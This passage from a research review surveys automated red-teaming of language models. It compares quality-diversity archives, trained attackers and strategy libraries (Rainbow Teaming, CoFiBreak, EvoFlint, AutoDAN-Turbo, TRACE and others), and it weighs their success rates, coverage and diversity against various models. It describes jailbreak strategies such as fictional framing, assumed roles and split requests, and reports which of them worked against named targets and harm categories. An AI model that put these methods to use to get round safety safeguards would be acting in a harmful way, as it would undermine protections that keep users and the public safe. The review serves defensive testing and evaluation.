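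CoFiBreak's greater variety may explain this. In the rarefaction count, it showed 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA. Little of that gap comes from packing more strategies into each conversation, since CoFiBreak's conversations contain 3.07 dictionary entries on average and SEMA's 2.67, a difference of only 15%. However, the count leaves out Crescendo, which was the strongest of the other attackers against Claude.

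The leading strategies also differed between targets. Fiction led on GPT-5-mini, while step-by-step requests led on Claude Opus 4.6, where prompts that press for specific details were also common. Many of the leading strategies on Claude also led on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stating the illicit aim openly worked more often on Gemini than on Claude. Since Song and colleagues replayed the same attacks on every target, these differences can't come from an attacker changing its mix of attempts. They could partly reflect which intents succeeded against each target, because some strategies suit some intents better.

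An attacker that had collapsed onto fiction would therefore have found GPT-5-mini's main weakness but missed Claude's. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of the uses on each target, so a developer who trained a model against only those ten would not have covered the other half.

CoFiBreak can also miss useful strategies, because its threshold depends on the training target. A strategy that never works on Llama 3.1 8B earns nothing for variety, even if it would work on Claude. Feng and colleagues later built SEMA-Auto, a successor to SEMA that reads replies and decides when to stop. They considered newer models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra out of reach for an attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a separate attacker against each. The success rate in one attempt on HarmBench averaged 59.6% across four such models, but SEMA-Auto has no reward for variety.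 Combining the two approaches would be an obvious next experiment.

### Which parts of the reward matter

Song and colleagues trained further versions of CoFiBreak, each with one part removed, and tested them on 30 HarmBench intents with five attempts each against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@5 (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7 | 93.3 | 0.259 |
| No strategy term | 57.3 | 90.0 | 0.235 |
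| No content terms | 60.0 | 93.3 | 0.177 |
| No intent removal | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.220 |
| No success threshold | 41.3 | 86.7 | 0.321 |

Removing the threshold has the clearest effect. The attacker then also earns rewards for varied failures, so single-attempt success falls to 41.3%. This version has the highest diversity in the table, so a tester who looked only at diversity would have chosen it.

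Removing either kind of variety reward also seems to lower success. Hong and colleagues suggested that exploring more widely helps an attacker find better attacks, and that could be happening here. But each rate in the first column comes from 150 attempts on the same 30 intents, so differences of less than about ten points could be chance. In the second column, a single intent changes the rate by 3.3 points.

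Weighting variety too heavily makes the attacker succeed less often. When Song and colleagues scaled all the variety terms together, the attacker broke all 30 intents within five attempts under a light weighting, 93.3% under the standard weighting, and 73.3% when the standard was roughly doubled. The right balance also depends on the attacker. With the same weights, a 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded more often than the standard one (78.0% in one attempt), but its attacks were less varied, with a diversity of 0.193. A developer who moves to a stronger attacker would probably have to retune the weights, much as Hong and colleagues had to tune theirs.

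None of these tests counts strategies. The diversity column measures distances between texts on the same intent without removing the intent, a version of the measure that Song and colleagues themselves advise against. By that measure the content terms matter more than the strategy term, as expected, since they reward textual distance directly. It is still unclear whether the strategy term is why CoFiBreak found up to twice as many strategies as SEMA. Labelling the attacks from the version without that term would settle the question.

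The seven training categories are also fixed, so the strategy term doesn't count an approach that fits none of them as new, though the content terms may still reward it if its text is different. Diversity fell to 0.229 with 20 categories instead of seven, so a finer list is not an easy fix. Song and colleagues suggest grouping attacks automatically during training so that new strategies could form their own categories, but they expect that this could make training unstable.

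## Keeping the best attack of each kind: Rainbow Teaming and its successors

Tava's attacker stopped using openings that still worked about half the time because another opening worked slightly more often. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing an attack only with others of the same kind. It can therefore keep an attack that splits its request even when one that uses fiction succeeds more often. CoFiBreak gets its variety by rewarding the attacker during training, whereas most quality-diversity methods leave the attacker model unchanged and build up a collection of attacks.

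### MAP-Elites step by step

Most of these methods derive from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It stores solutions in a grid called the archive. Before the search starts, the designer chooses the features that define the grid, such as an attack's category of harm and its strategy. Each cell holds the best solution found so far for one combination of features.

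At each step, the algorithm picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The algorithm stores the new solution in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. Otherwise, it discards the new solution.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply this kind of search to attacks on language models. Its version chooses a target cell first, favoring cells that hold weak attacks, and then has a language model rewrite a stored attack to fit that cell.

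Suppose, for example, that a grid has three categories of harm (fraud, malware and harassment) and three strategies (fiction, assumed role and splitting), which makes nine cells. A judge scores the target's replies from 0 to 1. The archive starts with two attacks: a fraud request framed as fiction, which scores 0.6, and a malware request that uses an assumed role, which scores 0.3.

| Step | Stored attack | Destination | New score | Occupant's score | Result |
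|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, fiction | Harassment, fiction | 0.5 | Empty | Stored |
| 2 | Malware, role | Fraud, role | 0.7 | Empty | Stored |
| 3 | Fraud, role | Malware, role | 0.8 | 0.3 | Replaces the occupant |
| 4 | Malware, role | Malware, splitting | 0.1 | Empty | Stored |
| 5 | Harassment, fiction | Fraud, fiction | 0.4 | 0.6 | Discarded |

A search that kept only the best attack would have dropped the malware attack at the start, because its score of 0.3 was below the best score of 0.6. Here the search keeps it and rewrites it into a fraud attack that scores 0.7, then rewrites that into a malware attack that scores 0.8. Samvelyan and colleagues call such intermediate attacks stepping stones.

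### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of an archive. Coverage is the fraction of cells that are filled. The quality-diversity score, or QD-score, is the sum of the scores in the filled cells. After step 5, the small archive has a coverage of 5/9, or 56%, and a QD-score of 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.7.

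Coverage counts the splitting attack although it failed almost completely, so a full archive can still contain many failures. The QD-score reflects quality, but it is the same for 50 cells with a score of 1 as for 100 cells with a score of 0.5. A tester therefore needs a third number, the share of cells that hold a successful attack. If a score of 0.5 counts as success, that share is 4/9 here.

Choosing an attacker by attack success rate (ASR) alone can favor one that leaves most of the archive empty. Suppose one attacker writes 1,000 attacks for a grid of ten harm categories and ten strategies, and 95% of them succeed. It covers every harm category but always uses fictional framing, so it fills only ten of the 100 cells. A second attacker spreads 1,000 attacks evenly over the grid, ten per cell, and only 30% succeed. If the attempts are independent, each cell has a 97% chance of containing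 at least one success, so the second attacker fills about 97 cells.

### What Rainbow Teaming found

Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of this size, with ten categories of harm and ten "attack styles". Llama 2 70B rewrote each stored attack twice, once to change the harm and once to change the style. The same model then compared the target's reply to the new attack with its reply to the attack already in that cell, and picked the more harmful reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because no new attack can outscore one that already has the maximum score.

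After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Newer models have long since replaced all four. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) reports that the method also helped test and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

These percentages are shares of cells, not of attempts. Two thousand steps amount to about 20 new attacks per cell. If each attack had an independent 12% chance of success, 92% of the cells would have at least one that worked. A 92% ASR from Rainbow Teaming is therefore not comparable with the single-attempt rates of Crescendo or SEMA.

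The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. In a separate test, Rainbow Teaming generated 1,000 attacks for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The attacks succeeded on 41 of the requests according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but on only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. Rainbow Teaming did better by both counts than PAIR, an earlier program that has a language model revise a message until it works.

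Stepping stones seem to help. Against Llama 2 7B, the full method did better than both a version that wrote every attack from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cell. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a model answers incorrectly, the full method filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for writing from scratch.

The archive alone doesn't prevent mode collapse. Rainbow Teaming normally discards a rewritten attack if its wording is too close to the original, which happens about a quarter of the time. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording where 1 means identical, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to copy the same effective prompts into many cells. The overlap between categories allowed this, since a single text can pass as both a role play and a hypothetical. Coverage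 alone would not distinguish this archive from the varied one.

Rainbow Teaming also doesn't check the style label. It files each attack under the style that the rewriting model was told to use, whether or not the model used it. Samvelyan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a classifier could make mistakes and the rewriting model might otherwise leave out whole categories. But style coverage then partly measures which styles the program requested.

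An archive is also specific to its target. Attacks found against Mistral 7B worked on that model 96% of the time but on Llama 2 7B only 1% of the time. Attacks found against Llama 2 7B worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time. A likely reason is that crude attacks already work on a weak model, so the search does little to improve them. A developer who reuses last year's archive on a stronger model could see the attacks in most cells fail and wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

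### Training a model on its own archive

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the archives to make Llama 2 7B safer. They ran the search 15 times, producing 15 archives with 1,500 attacks in total, and trained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of them. Before training, 92% of the 300 attacks in the other three archives succeeded. Afterwards, only one (0.3%) did.

They also repeated the whole search against the trained model, and it found a working attack for 39% of cells, down from 92%. This is a better test than the 300 stored attacks, because the search could look for weaknesses that remained after training. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance of success per new attack fell from about 12% to 2.4%.

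These results don't show that the model would resist a different attacker, because the training attacks, the 300 test attacks and the repeated search all came from one rewriting model, Llama 2 70B, using the same ten styles. The target was trained to refuse every style in the tests. It could have learned to recognize Llama 2 70B's attacks while remaining vulnerable to attacks written differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-trained target had a similar weakness against older jailbreaks written by people.

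Samvelyan and colleagues tested one outside attacker, PAIR, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero after the training. They took this as evidence of safety against unfamiliar attacks. The evidence is limited because PAIR rarely succeeded against this model even before the training, and each of its attacks was a single message. A proper test of resistance would need strong attackers using strategies that the training left out, including some that work over several turns.

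### What later versions changed

Two successors appeared in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, Ruby Teaming adds a memory of successful attacks as a third dimension of the archive. Ferret writes several versions of each attack, drops those that don't fit the intended category of harm, and uses a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. The category check addresses part of the labelling problem, but it doesn't cover styles.

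*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) argues that both methods are still narrow in design, because keeping one attack per cell throws away good attacks that could have led to others. RainbowPlus stores every attack that a judge considers more than 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe reply. It scores each attack separately, so it doesn't have to compare a new attack with all those already in the cell.

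Against Ministral 8B, an older open model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 different attacks, while Rainbow Teaming's archive held 100. On one of the six datasets used as starting points, a version of RainbowPlus that reported only the best attack in each cell reached an ASR of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 steps, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the writer and a 1-billion-parameter model as the judge. The original Rainbow Teaming used a 70-billion-parameter model for both jobs and ran for twice as many steps, so the smaller setup may have put it at a disadvantage.

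Several attacks per cell are useful to a developer, who can learn little from one fictional attack about how many other fictions would work. But having a hundred times more attacks doesn't necessarily make them much more varied. The two methods had similar diversity scores, and Dang and colleagues calculated theirs from a single attack per cell. The roughly 100 attacks in an average cell could all be variants of one text.

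Wang and colleagues went back to training the attackers. Their grid has 14 categories of harm and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and they divide the styles among four small attacker models. Each attacker receives a harm category and a style, and its reward is the product of three numbers: the probability that the reply falls into that category, the probability that the attack has that style, and the harmfulness of the reply. For example, if the category probability is 0.8 and the harmfulness is 0.9, an attack with a style probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.65. An equally harmful attack that falls back on another style, with a style probability of 0.2, gets only 0.14.

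Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker in turn the remaining style that it already produces most often. This reduces the pressure on any one model to abandon a weaker style, since that style may be most of what it is assigned. Wang and colleagues report improvements of 27.63% in coverage and 25.97% in QD-score over earlier training methods. These gains are partly expected, because their reward is closely related to both measures and the earlier methods had no such reward.

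*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) moved the search from texts to strategies. Each attack is a short list of choices, including a strategy, a persona, and an encoding that disguises the text. A program assembles the message from templates. Changing one choice always gives a readable attack, and a developer can see which choice made the difference.

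Mitra's grid combines six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length, for 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them, or 16.7%, and coverage stopped growing after about 20 of 30 rounds. Mitra takes this plateau to mean the search had run long enough. But some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. The templates and the request are fixed, so a given strategy and encoding will tend to produce messages of similar length. If each of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding could produce only one range of length, even a perfect search would stop at 36 cells. Coverage is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how many cells an attack could fill.

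The search found different weaknesses in different models. Hypothetical framing combined with a simple letter-substitution code worked on GPT-4o-mini, and direct requests in the same code worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ambiguous replies at best. All three models are now several generations old. The judge only checked for typical refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies, mostly by scoring ambiguous replies as refusals. Its scale had just a few levels, and every attack on Claude received the same middling score, so the search had no basis for choosing which ones to build on.

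### Gaps outside the grid

The main objection to all these archives is that they reveal only the gaps their designers thought of. For example, Wang and colleagues list Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles, plus one of their own. Five of the ten concern wording (slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play and uncommon dialects), and the other five are role play, hypothetical questions, historical settings, appeals to emotion and posing as an authority. These styles cover two of the five escalation patterns that recur in multi-turn attacks, fictional framing and the assumed professional role. They omit topic drift, successive concessions and splitting a request, so a tester could fill all 100 cells without trying any of those three.

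Adding cells helps only with strategies that somebody has already named. An alternative is to let groups form during the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) does this by grouping similar attacks into species. Most parents for new attacks come from these species, but a species that goes seven rounds without improving can no longer supply parents.

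Grouping attacks into species doesn't require a grid, but someone still has to decide which attacks count as similar. Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity. One is the usual distance between embeddings. The other uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and treats two attacks as close if each implies the other. They also compared two ways of forming species. In the first, an attack joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member, its leader. In the second, attacks join through chains of neighbors, so A and C can end up in the same species because both are close to B, even if they have little in common.

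They first sorted the same 3,139 attacks in all four ways:

| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Share of grouped attacks in the largest species | Attacks grouped with another topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Leader | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding distance | Chains | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Mutual implication | Chains | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

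The same collection contains ten kinds of attack or 463, depending on the method. The designer's assumptions are now built into the similarity measure instead of the grid, which makes them harder to see.

Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 attacks per run. The 50 best attacks had a median score of 0.80 with chains under either measure, 0.69 or 0.63 with leaders, depending on the measure, and 0.60 without species. Results varied so much between runs that the differences between chains and leaders could be due to chance. In all versions, the best attacks became more alike as the search went on.

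The number of species was also a poor guide to variety. Mutual implication with chains typically ended with two species, one of which held nearly all the attacks. Its best attacks scored as high as any, but many were variants of a few starting prompts. Of the 70 ungrouped attacks in its highest score range, 34 traced back to one prompt. Embedding distance with chains kept 21 species in that range, covering 20 topics.

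That is the most encouraging result in the study, but it concerns topics, not strategies, and a tester who starts from a benchmark already knows the topics. Song and colleagues had found that embeddings mainly reflect an attack's intent, so two fictional attacks on different topics will probably land in separate species, while a fictional attack and a split request on the same topic may share one. Removing the intent from the embeddings first, as CoFiBreak does, might produce species that correspond to strategies.

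Speciation therefore only partly resolves the objection. It can preserve a strategy that nobody has named, but only if the attacker generates it. In all of these methods, a language model or a set of templates produces the new attacks, and a strategy that it never produces will be missing with or without a grid.

### From single prompts to conversations

All the archives so far store single messages. Mitra's grid includes a multi-turn strategy, but the program describes several turns within one message and queries the target once. For a real conversation, a cell has to describe a sequence of strategies, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns. If each of five turns could use any of seven strategies, there would be 7⁵, or 16,807, sequences for every category of harm. A search of 2,000 steps could visit at most 12% of them, even if it covered only one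 category. Recording only the opening and closing strategies would reduce the number to 49, but would put very different conversations in the same cell.

MRT-Ferret, a multi-turn version of Ferret, seems to have been the first attempt to use an archive for conversations. João Soares developed it for an Amazon competition in which some teams attacked coding assistants and others defended them. *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* (Soares, 2025) describes an archive organized by type of malicious code and attack style. The program rewrites a stored entry to change both, sends the new versions to the target, and scores the replies. The best version enters the archive only if it differs enough from what is already there. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), the competition team's report, presents MRT-Ferret as one of several kinds of attack, with a planner that chooses among them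 for each target. MRT-Ferret keeps Rainbow Teaming's kind of grid, but each cell contains a set of prompts scored as a conversation instead of a single prompt. The cell's label still gives only the overall attack style, not the path the conversation takes.

A later multi-turn system, *FERRET* (2026), is unrelated despite its name. It develops its own prompts, expands them into conversations and applies seven strategies, three of which use images.

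*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to storing a path. Each entry in its archive is a plan with several phases, each with a goal and a maximum number of turns. A language model can replace a phase, reorder the phases or combine phases from two plans. Another model turns the plan into a conversation for a particular intent, so one plan can serve many intents.

EvoFlint's grid has only one feature, the category of harm. Within a category, the program again uses embeddings to measure how far a new plan's description is from its nearest neighbors, and it compares the plan's results with theirs. A plan can enter the grid by being unusual or by outperforming similar plans, so a near-copy of a successful plan usually doesn't get in. The program measures results by the share of trials that succeed and by how harmful the most harmful reply in any turn is. A plan that gets a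 partly harmful reply in the fourth turn and then fails therefore ranks above one that the target refuses throughout, which lets the search build on partial success.

With only three trials per plan, a weak plan can look strong by chance. Suppose 15 new plans each have a true success rate of 20%. The chance that a given plan succeeds at least twice in three trials is about 10%, but the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 81%. The search will therefore probably record a plan as working at least two thirds of the time when its true rate is 20%. Single-message searches can make the same mistake, but repeating a whole conversation takes more compute than repeating a single message.

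On 159 HarmBench intents, EvoFlint succeeded on 98.7% against GPT-4o, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all four targets. EvoFlint averaged 72.1%, and X-Teaming came second with 44.0%. Qiao and colleagues credit the reuse of evolved plans for the difference, but they don't report a run without the archive, which would be needed to confirm this. Each attacker used its own default settings, and EvoFlint's search alone could take 1,350 conversations per target (six categories, 15 plans, five rounds and three trials). MT-JailBench had already shown how much X-Teaming's success depends on its budget. X-Teaming also completed only 94 of the 159 intents against Claude. GPT-4o was the judge both during EvoFlint's search and in the final scoring, so the search may have selected plans that exploit that judge's mistakes.

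The breakdown by category is more informative than the averages:

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 91% | 88% |
| Illegal activity | 9% | 36% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 0% | 47% |
| All six categories | 35.8% | 59.7% |

A developer can see from this where to start, which a single ASR would not show. The zero means none of EvoFlint's plans worked within its budget. Qiao and colleagues attribute it to special safeguards in Claude and suggest testing whether it holds with longer searches and different starting plans.

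But the table sorts failures by what the attacker asked for and doesn't show how it asked. There is less evidence that the strategies varied. After five rounds against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans, and Qiao and colleagues describe six, one from each category. Four use a professional or research pretext and two use fictional or hypothetical framing, so all six would fit under two of the five common escalation patterns. The other 33 may be more varied, and the framing doesn't determine the whole path of a conversation. Still, Zhang and colleagues concluded from their fifteen-run comparison that the number of named strategies matters less than whether the conversations expose different weaknesses. Finding that out for EvoFlint would require labeling the successful conversations turn by turn and counting the strategies in them.

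## Building and reusing a strategy library: AutoDAN-Turbo and later systems

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes GOAT, an attacker from Meta in which a language model chooses from seven techniques. The paper gives a partial turn-by-turn count of the techniques used in successful conversations. The seven techniques form a small strategy library, which is a stored collection of described strategies from which an attacker selects. People wrote GOAT's library, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo and several later systems add to theirs as they attack.

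### A list written by people

GOAT's attacker model is given instructions that describe seven techniques, drawn from manual red teaming and published research. Two control the form of the target's answer, for instance by ruling out its usual refusals. Three ask for harmless content alongside the harmful request, and two wrap the request in a hypothetical scenario or a fictional persona. Before each message, the attacker notes what the last reply contained, how close it is to the goal and which technique to use next. A tester can add a technique by describing it, without retraining the attacker.

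Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on the 100 intents in JailbreakBench, with at most five turns per conversation and ten conversations per intent. It succeeded on 97% of the intents against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, both of which newer models have since replaced. It also beat a version of Crescendo that used the same attacker model and number of turns.

The attacker had a library of seven techniques, but its successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario. Many also assigned the target a persona. By the last turn, the techniques were used more evenly. The count excludes failed conversations, so it is unclear whether the attacker rarely tried other openings or tried them without success. In Song and colleagues' comparison, GOAT's attacks were less varied than those of Crescendo, which has only one strategy.

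GOAT also starts every conversation with the same list, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. X-Teaming writes a new pool of plans for each intent and doesn't carry the successful ones over to the next intent.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own list

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *AutoDAN-Turbo* to discover attack strategies and store them in a library. It writes single messages, so it isn't a conversational attacker, but PLAGUE and TRACE later used similar libraries for conversations.

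In AutoDAN-Turbo, a strategy is any change to a message that raises the judge's score. The program starts with an empty library and attacks each of 50 intents up to 150 times, while the judge scores every reply from 1 to 10. The program then picks two attempts on the same intent at random. If the second scored higher, another language model, the summarizer, compares the two and gives the difference a name and a one-sentence definition. The summarizer's prompt includes the names and definitions already in the library, with an instruction to return an existing entry if the strategy isn't new.

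Each entry records the gain in score and the target's reply to the weaker attempt. When the target gives a similar reply in a later attack, the program finds the entries whose recorded replies are closest to it in meaning and keeps the half with the largest gains. The reasoning is that a change that got past one reply may get past a similar one. If the best entry gained more than 5 points, the attacker uses that entry alone. If the best gain was from 2 to 5 points, it can combine several entries. If no entry reached 2 points, it has to avoid them and try something new. The program keeps adding entries in the same way during later attacks.

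Liu and colleagues' description of this as discovery from scratch, without human intervention, is only partly true. The summarizer's instructions list 40 ready-made persuasion techniques and let it use their names, and the attacker's instructions also ask for persuasion methods. With this list, the summarizer will probably describe many changes as persuasion, even when something else made the difference.

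### What the library contributed

AutoDAN-Turbo's library reached 73 entries with Gemma 7B as attacker and summarizer, and 56 with Llama 3 70B. The smaller library did slightly better, with an average success rate of 57.7% over eight targets compared with 56.4%, though the models using the libraries also differed. Rainbow Teaming came next with 33.1%. All eight targets are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues tested on the same 400 HarmBench intents that AutoDAN-Turbo had learned from, but success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

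To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 entries with Llama 2 7B as both attacker and target. With this library fixed, the same attacker succeeded on 27.5% of intents against its original target and on 31.8% to 48.0% against six others. They take this as strong transfer, but the other targets may have been easier to attack. The comparison also doesn't include the same attacker with an empty library, which would show how much the 21 entries contributed.

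They then let the library grow during the new attacks. These are four of the 49 combinations of attacker and target they tried:

| Attacker | Target | Entries before and after | Success before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gemini Pro | 21, 21 | 48.0, 48.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | 21, 25 | 40.0, 44.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | 21, 34 | 33.4, 34.5 |
| Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | 21, 35 | 33.8, 36.4 |

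The number of new entries is evidently a poor guide to how much they help. In one case, four new entries accompanied a gain of 4.9 points, while in another, thirteen accompanied a gain of 1.1 points.

The Llama 2 7B attacker never added an entry to the library, even against six new targets, while every other attacker added between 2 and 14 against the same targets. The 21 entries therefore reflected the limits of one attacker rather than the full range of strategies that could work. A tester who watched only that attacker would have seen the library stop growing and might have thought it complete, just as the estimates of unseen strategies are misleadingly low for a collapsed attacker.

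Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues waited until 3,000 iterations had passed without a new entry, then added seven strategies from academic papers. The library grew by 12 to 14 entries, so the attacker had evidently combined the new strategies with old ones or developed them further. The success rate rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in three of the four attacker-target pairs. In the fourth, Gemma 7B against GPT-4 Turbo, it reportedly rose from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the main results give the starting rate as 83.8%. If 83.8% is correct, the rate fell by about two points.

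Some of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes don't involve the library. The program looks up entries by the target's last reply, so the first attempt on every intent uses no entry. Successful attacks on Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro took 2.8 attempts on average. If every attempt had the same chance of success, more than a third of those successes would have come on the first attempt.

### What later systems add

| System | Where entries come from | How the attacker chooses among them |
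|---|---|---|
| GOAT | People | Its own reasoning about the conversation |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Its own improved attempts, optionally people | Similar replies, then largest past gain |
| AutoRedTeamer | Research papers and combinations of their ideas | Past success, cost and earlier use |
| PLAGUE | Its own successful plans, plus two based on Crescendo | Similar intents |
| TRACE | Its own successful and failed attempts | Similar tasks, then past success |

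*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for new strategies in published research. One component searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, ranks them by novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising attacks. It also combines ideas from several papers. The system then tests each attack on part of HarmBench and revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. A memory records how often the system has used each attack, how often it succeeded and what it cost.

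In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of HarmBench intents against Llama 3.1 70B, and AutoDAN-Turbo on 67%. AutoDAN-Turbo was ahead on GPT-4o, by 76% to 69%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28% and AutoDAN-Turbo 2%. A fixed template called Pliny reached 14% on Claude, outperforming AutoDAN-Turbo's library, which had taken about 60,000 model calls to build. AutoRedTeamer needed only 82 calls to prepare, but it started from attacks that other researchers had already developed. Newer models have since replaced all three targets.

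Papers can improve coverage by supplying strategies that the attacker model would never have invented. This still leaves out unpublished strategies, and the target's developers may have trained against the published ones. The 30% threshold keeps out attacks that don't work, but it could also exclude a strategy that succeeds on only 10% of intents, even if nothing else works on those.

*PLAGUE* (2025) applies a library to whole conversations. A planner writes a series of steps, and the attacker follows all but the last, then repeatedly attempts the intent itself. If the attack succeeds, the plan enters the library. For a new intent, the planner receives up to two plans that worked on similar intents, or a random one if it finds fewer than two. The library starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo.

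This retrieval method addresses a problem with AutoDAN-Turbo. *PLAGUE* reports that AutoDAN-Turbo retrieved very little in the paper's tests, and that only human-written strategies seemed to improve the attack's success. The paper suggests that a target's replies to similar requests may vary too much to retrieve useful entries. Searching by intent avoids that difficulty but can tie a strategy to a topic. If fictional framing works on the first fraud request, later fraud requests will start from a fictional example, and a plan that worked on malware may never be tried on fraud.

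PLAGUE succeeded on 81.4% of intents against OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% against Claude Opus 4.1, both of which now have successors. Ablations that added or swapped components indicate that retrieval raised success, but that variety depended mainly on the planner. Replacing PLAGUE's planner with ActorBreaker's raised diversity by 15% with little loss of success. ActorBreaker's own attacks were more varied than PLAGUE's, although it has no memory and succeeded much less often. A memory of successful plans therefore seems to improve an attacker's success rate more than its variety.

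*TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the harmful task. The program divides the task into steps and uses its strategy library for steps that the agent refuses. Each library entry describes how a conversation should progress over several turns.

TRACE maintains its strategy library in a way that addresses two weaknesses of AutoDAN-Turbo. It merges a new strategy with an existing one if they have the same structure and suit the same tasks. It also revises entries in response to failures, but only after the same kind of failure has recurred, so a single mistaken verdict has less effect. Success on one kind of task raises an entry's priority for similar tasks, and repeated failure can exclude it. After these changes, the library held more than 30 entries.

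On AdvCUA, a benchmark of attacks on computer systems, TRACE succeeded on 62% of tasks against OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5. AutoDAN-Turbo, which wasn't designed for agents, succeeded on none. Against Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, TRACE succeeded on 54% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The percentages all fit a total of 26 tasks, so a single task probably changes a success rate by almost four percentage points.

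TRACE's success rate on Codex fell from 62% to 38% when the agent had an additional safety filter. Zeng and colleagues credit the library for the remaining success. However, TRACE also divides tasks into steps and resumes after a failure without starting over, and they don't report a run without the library. Their results therefore don't show how much the merging or the lessons from failure contributed.

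### Why a large library can give narrow coverage

An attacker can store a strategy and never use it. AutoDAN-Turbo favors the entries with the largest past gains, so it may never choose an entry with a smaller gain, even for an intent where that entry would have worked. Unlike Rainbow Teaming's archive, a library isn't divided into cells, so entries with quite different strategies compete for selection.

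Learning from success can make the imbalance worse, much as GRPO does in training. If the attacker always picks the entry with the most recorded successes, it will never try an equally good entry that hasn't succeeded yet. AutoRedTeamer works against this by also choosing attacks it has rarely used.

An attacker with a library of 50 entries might make 1,000 attempts, each with one entry. Suppose it uses three entries 400, 300 and 200 times, another 20 five times each, and the remaining 27, more than half the library, not at all. Three entries then account for 90% of the attempts, and the effective number of entries is about 4.9.

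Five attempts may also be too few to find out whether an entry works. An entry that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. The attacker would then have no recorded success that might lead it to try that entry again.

Near-duplicates also make the library look larger than it is. If the two most popular entries are both fictional framing under different names, merging them lowers the effective number to about 3.0. AutoDAN-Turbo relies on its summarizer to catch duplicates, but the summarizer might treat a new combination of known techniques as a new strategy. One of Liu and colleagues' examples combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users, both of which are on the ready-made list. The 40 techniques on that list can form 780 pairs, so a library could grow very large just by combining known techniques.

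AutoDAN-Turbo's library stopped growing, which suggests that the summarizer often recognized repetition. But the attacks were still fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67 among ten attacks on the same intent. Song and colleagues measured only slightly higher similarity for attacks that shared both an intent and a strategy, though the embedding models may differ. Liu and colleagues also found a similarity of only 0.33 between attacks on different intents, but the change of topic could account for most of that difference.

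A noisy judge can fill the library with strategies that don't work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real improvement and the judge detects all of them. If it also wrongly scores 10% of the other 950 as improvements, 95 of the 145 candidate strategies, about two thirds, are false. Ranking them by gain doesn't solve this, because a large scoring error can look like a large improvement. AutoDAN-Turbo's published algorithm doesn't lower an entry's recorded gain if the entry later fails. Its pseudocode also counts a tie as an improvement, although the paper's text requires a higher score.

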